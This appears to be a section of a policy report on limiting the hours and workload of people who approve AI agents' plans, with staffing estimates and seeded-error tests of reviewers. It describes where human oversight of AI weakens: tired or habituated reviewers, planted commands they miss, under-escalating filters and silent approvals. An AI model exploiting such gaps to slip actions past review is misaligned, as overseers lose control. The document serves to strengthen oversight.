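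### Confident reviewers and irreversible mistakes

An employer can't count on tired reviewers to stop themselves. Van Dongen's volunteers barely noticed their decline over two weeks of short nights, and rested people can be overconfident too. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a controlled study of 36 people overseeing a coding agent. They felt confident but missed hidden defects because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would have exposed the defects.

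Reviewers should still be able to stop work by reporting that they are too tired, but they shouldn't be able to work longer just because they say they feel fine. Mitchell and colleagues make a related argument for breaks and rotation, which don't depend on a reviewer's judgment and so still work when it has deteriorated.

Duty limits are most valuable where the reviewer is the last check on an action that cannot be undone, such as sending a payment abroad or cutting power in a way that injures someone. They matter less for changes to code, because a programmer can usually restore an earlier version of a file, and colleagues or automated tests may catch the error later. Before setting limits, an employer should see whether the AI system could make the change in stages or test it on a copy, since a reversible mistake is less dangerous however tired the reviewer is.

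### Rested people who don't read

Limits on hours would not have solved the problem for Anthropic's testers, who missed most of the planted commands even early in their sessions. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) finds a similar habit among people who review code changes written by AI agents. Over time, approval rates rose by 9.1 percentage points among 241 reviewers of Copilot's changes and by 3.8 points among 95 reviewers of Devin's. Among reviewers whose rate changed noticeably, 65% approved more often.

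Better agents would also get more approvals, but the paper's analysis of reviewers' comments suggests habit more than justified trust. This objection to duty limits is close to decisive for a programmer with a coding agent, who is usually awake and working by day, so a cap on hours would not address the main problem.

The argument against duty limits is much weaker for a night desk, where a reviewer can be both sleepy and used to approving. Reducing sleepiness still helps, even if the habit remains. The employer would need to limit hours and also keep reviewers reading carefully, for example by sending them fewer routine requests or planting errors for them to catch.

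### The risk that companies drop human review

Duty limits make human review more expensive, and companies already have reasons to do less of it. Pistillo and colleagues quote an Anthropic figure that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. As companies automate the other steps, the remaining human steps cause more of the delay, and a competitor that skips them saves time.

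This objection is serious wherever human review is optional, because a limit on programmers' approval hours would probably lead more of them to let agents run unattended. That may do little harm for routine commands, since Anthropic's classifier caught far more planted commands than its testers did.

For high-stakes work, duty limits should apply only where a law, licence or contract already requires a person to approve the plan. Pistillo and colleagues want companies to list the decisions that only people may authorise, such as large training runs and shutdowns of agents. If a regulator made that list binding, a company could not save money by removing the reviewer. It could still submit fewer plans, which would often be good.

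### Proposals without numbers

Several publications from 2026 propose limits on reviewers' work:

- Reid and colleagues want organisations to set a maximum load for each reviewer, risk level and period of time. If the load exceeds it, the organisation must slow the system down, pause low-priority agents or add reviewers.
- Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, propose legal instruments that software can enforce and that set the rate of escalation in advance. A flood of escalations would narrow what the agent may do or require a second approver. They acknowledge that their design doesn't control how well a person evaluates each request.
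- *Habituation at the Gate* recommends rotation, so that no one reviews too large a share of agents' changes, and a second look at long runs of approvals by one person.
- Mitchell and colleagues propose enforced breaks, rotation and shifts.

None of these proposals specifies a number of hours, minutes or plans. That caution is understandable given the evidence, but employers still have to choose numbers when they schedule reviewers.

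### An illustrative rule

The rule below is an illustration that no regulator has proposed, and its numbers are judgments based on other occupations. It is meant for a team that must be available at any hour to approve AI plans for a critical service.

| Subject | Illustrative clause | Precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Duty period | At most 10 hours, or 8 if any of it falls between 2 and 6 a.m. | Shorter duties for American pilots who start at night |
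| Rest | At least 10 hours between duties, or 12 before a duty that includes the circadian low; no more than three such nights in a row; no reviewing within 30 minutes of waking | The FAA's 2024 order for controllers; the pilots' limit on consecutive nights; advice on sleep inertia |
| Time on task | At most 60 minutes without a break by day and 30 at night, then at least 10 minutes away from plans; at most four hours in total per duty | Europe's 20-minute rule for baggage screeners; Uber's four-hour limit for safety drivers |
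| Workload cap | One standard plan for every 15 minutes on task, so at most 16 in four hours; long plans count as more than one | The American cap on Pap smear slides, prorated by the hour |
| Individual cap | A supervisor sets a lower cap for anyone whose measured performance requires it, and reassesses it every six months | The same slide rule |
| Handoff | The outgoing reviewer explains what the agent has done, what is still open and what could go wrong; the incoming reviewer repeats the essentials; a half-read plan starts again from the beginning | I-PASS training for medical residents |
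| Waiver | Up to two extra hours of duty and one extra hour on task, for one person and one duty, after a face-to-face assessment by someone with no stake in the plan; the employer records the reasons and reviews all waivers each year | Waivers for nuclear plant staff; pilots' two-hour extensions |
| No fit reviewer available | The plan waits | Control towers that suspend a runway procedure when no supervisor is free |

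The limits are stricter at night because sleepiness and time on task worsen each other's effects. The 60- and 30-minute figures have the weakest support. Experienced baggage screeners lose little accuracy over half an hour at an ordinary pace, but none of the field studies tested longer sessions overnight. A reviewer who reaches the limit mid-plan should be allowed to finish it, since stopping halfway creates a new chance of error.

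The workload cap depends on how the employer counts plans. The exchange between five agents that Passi and Singh describe would take half an hour just to read, so it should count as at least two standard plans. If every plan counted the same, reviewers would have a reason to choose short plans and rush long ones. The waiver allows more time but not a faster pace, so a manager can't use it to get 30 plans approved in an hour.

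An employer also has to keep reviewers in practice. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) describes the American rule that reactor operators keep an active licence only if they work at least seven eight-hour or five 12-hour shifts in each calendar quarter. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before resuming. Gan and Gan suggest that organisations require a minimum amount of checking without automated help. Such a requirement matters if better filters leave reviewers with few plans to read.

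The last clause, that silence must never count as approval, does the most to protect the others. If a plan could go ahead when nobody answered in time, every limit on hours would create a period when plans could pass unreviewed. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, a Russian-language report, describes a similar default in software. OpenAI's models must get permission from a central service before they produce an answer, and if that service fails, the company blocks all their requests until it recovers. OpenAI already applied this to its most advanced research and planned to extend it.

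Some plans can't wait, such as disconnecting a failing power line to protect the rest of the grid. The operator has to decide in advance which protective actions the system may take alone and which an on-duty engineer will take by hand. For other plans, when few reviewers are on duty, they can hold anything doubtful until morning. Gan and Gan's mathematical model estimates how much this might help. In one example, reviewers working without their usual automated checker catch 50% of errors if they wrongly reject 5% of sound work, and 79% if they wrongly reject 20%. These are calculated figures, and every wrongly rejected plan causes a delay.

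### How many reviewers the rule would need

The following estimate assumes that reviewers work 40 hours a week and spend half of that time reviewing plans, that each plan takes 15 minutes, and that plans arrive evenly day and night. None of these assumptions is based on measurements. The estimate leaves out holidays, sickness and training.

One seat that is always in use needs 168 hours of reviewing a week. Each reviewer supplies 20, so the seat needs 8.4 reviewers. Two of them would be on duty at any time and take turns. The seat handles four plans an hour, or 96 a day, so a desk that receives 1,000 plans a day needs about 10.4 seats and 88 reviewers.

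The total falls if people spend five hours of an eight-hour day on task, or if the AI system escalates fewer plans:

| Plans a day | Reviewers, 4 hours on task in 8 | Reviewers, 5 hours on task in 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 88 | 70 |
| 500 | 44 | 35 |
| 200 | 18 | 14 |

Five hours on task would break the illustrative rule's four-hour limit. If each reviewer spent seven hours on task, 50 people could review all 1,000 plans. The four-hour limit raises that number to 88, and the cost of the 38 extra jobs might tempt a company to drop human review. If each person works 44 weeks a year, covering absences raises the number of reviewers from 88 to 104.

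At a small site, the cost depends mainly on how quickly plans need an answer. Twenty plans a day take five hours to review, and two people could do this if the plans can wait for office hours. Keeping one person on duty around the clock takes at least five people, even though each would have little to do.

Escalating fewer plans to reviewers is often the cheapest change, and better software can make it possible. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. If each system produced 1,000 plans a day, the first would need 35 reviewers and the second 26. But Turan's simulation illustrates that a filter that escalates too little lets dangerous actions through without review.

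An employer can also save money by reviewing faster without admitting it. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives a simple test for this:

V × L ≤ C

V is the number of items to review in a period, L is the time a proper review takes, and C is the reviewing time available. A desk that receives 1,000 plans a day has a weekly V of 7,000, and if L is 15 minutes, it needs 1,750 hours of reviewing. Forty reviewers who supply 800 hours (C) would have just under seven minutes per plan. *Flow-by-Flow* cites evidence that patent examiners tend to search less and grant more patents when a promotion reduces their hours per application, and that those patents are less likely to be valid.

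### Measuring detection with seeded errors

An employer could replace many of these assumptions with its own data by planting flawed plans (seeded errors) in the normal queue. If a reviewer approves one, the software blocks the plan and tells the reviewer afterwards. Pistillo and colleagues cite a precedent from American clinical laboratories, which must process samples with known but undisclosed results alongside patient samples.

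AI companies have tested their automated monitors in a similar way, but Pistillo and colleagues know of no published test of the people who review what the monitors flag. They quote Anthropic's statement that it "did not run extensive evaluations" of its human review steps. They work at Apollo Research, which has run some of the tests on monitors, so it has experience with the method and possibly an interest in its wider use.

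The software would place seeded plans at random times to show how detection changes over a duty, and would record the hour, the reviewer's time on task and the number of plans already reviewed. Time and volume normally rise together, so the employer would also have to vary the pace at random. If a reviewer gets two plans an hour on some days and four on others, three hours on task means six plans on the slow days and 12 on the fast ones. If detection declines after the same number of hours on task at both paces, that suggests tiredness. If it declines after the same number of plans, a workload cap is the better remedy.

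The employer should count false alarms as well as missed errors, because a reviewer who rejects everything would appear perfect. Gan and Gan recommend a standard measure of how well someone tells good items from bad:

d′ = z(share of flawed plans rejected) − z(share of sound plans rejected)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve. Suppose a reviewer rejects 80% of flawed plans and 5% of sound ones early in the day, which gives a d′ of about 2.5. Later the same reviewer rejects 70% and 2%, which gives about 2.6. The reviewer now catches fewer flawed plans, but can still tell them from sound ones about as well and has only become more reluctant to reject plans, which shorter hours might not fix.

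By a standard calculation, reliably showing that detection falls from 80% to 70% between the first and fourth hours on task takes about 290 seeded plans in each of those hours. If the desk reviews 1,000 plans a day and 2% are seeded, spread evenly over four hours on task, it would reach that number in about two months.

Measuring one person takes much longer. At 16 plans a day, with the same 2% of plans seeded, a reviewer would need more than 300 working days to see 100 seeded plans. The alternative is a separate test, for which Gan and Gan calculate that 100 flawed and 100 sound cases give d′ with a standard error of about 0.25. At 15 minutes each, those cases would take 50 hours. Even then, if a reviewer caught 80 of the 100 flaws, their true detection rate could plausibly be from about 71% to 87%. Individual results can therefore identify a clearly weak reviewer but can't rank the others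 finely, so most people would have to share a cap based on the whole desk's results.

Seeded errors, like planted threats at airports, probably make reviewers look better than they are. Pistillo and colleagues note that people also behave differently when they suspect a test. Reid and colleagues suggest also using real past cases. One group of reviewers would have enough time to judge these cases, and the employer would compare their answers with what reviewers catch under a normal load. The comparison would include kinds of mistakes that nobody thought to plant.

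The results could justify loosening the rule as well as tightening it. If reviewers detected as many errors in a fifth hour on task as in the first, by day and by night, the employer would have good reason to raise the four-hour limit to five. At 1,000 plans a day, that would reduce the number of reviewers from 88 to 70.
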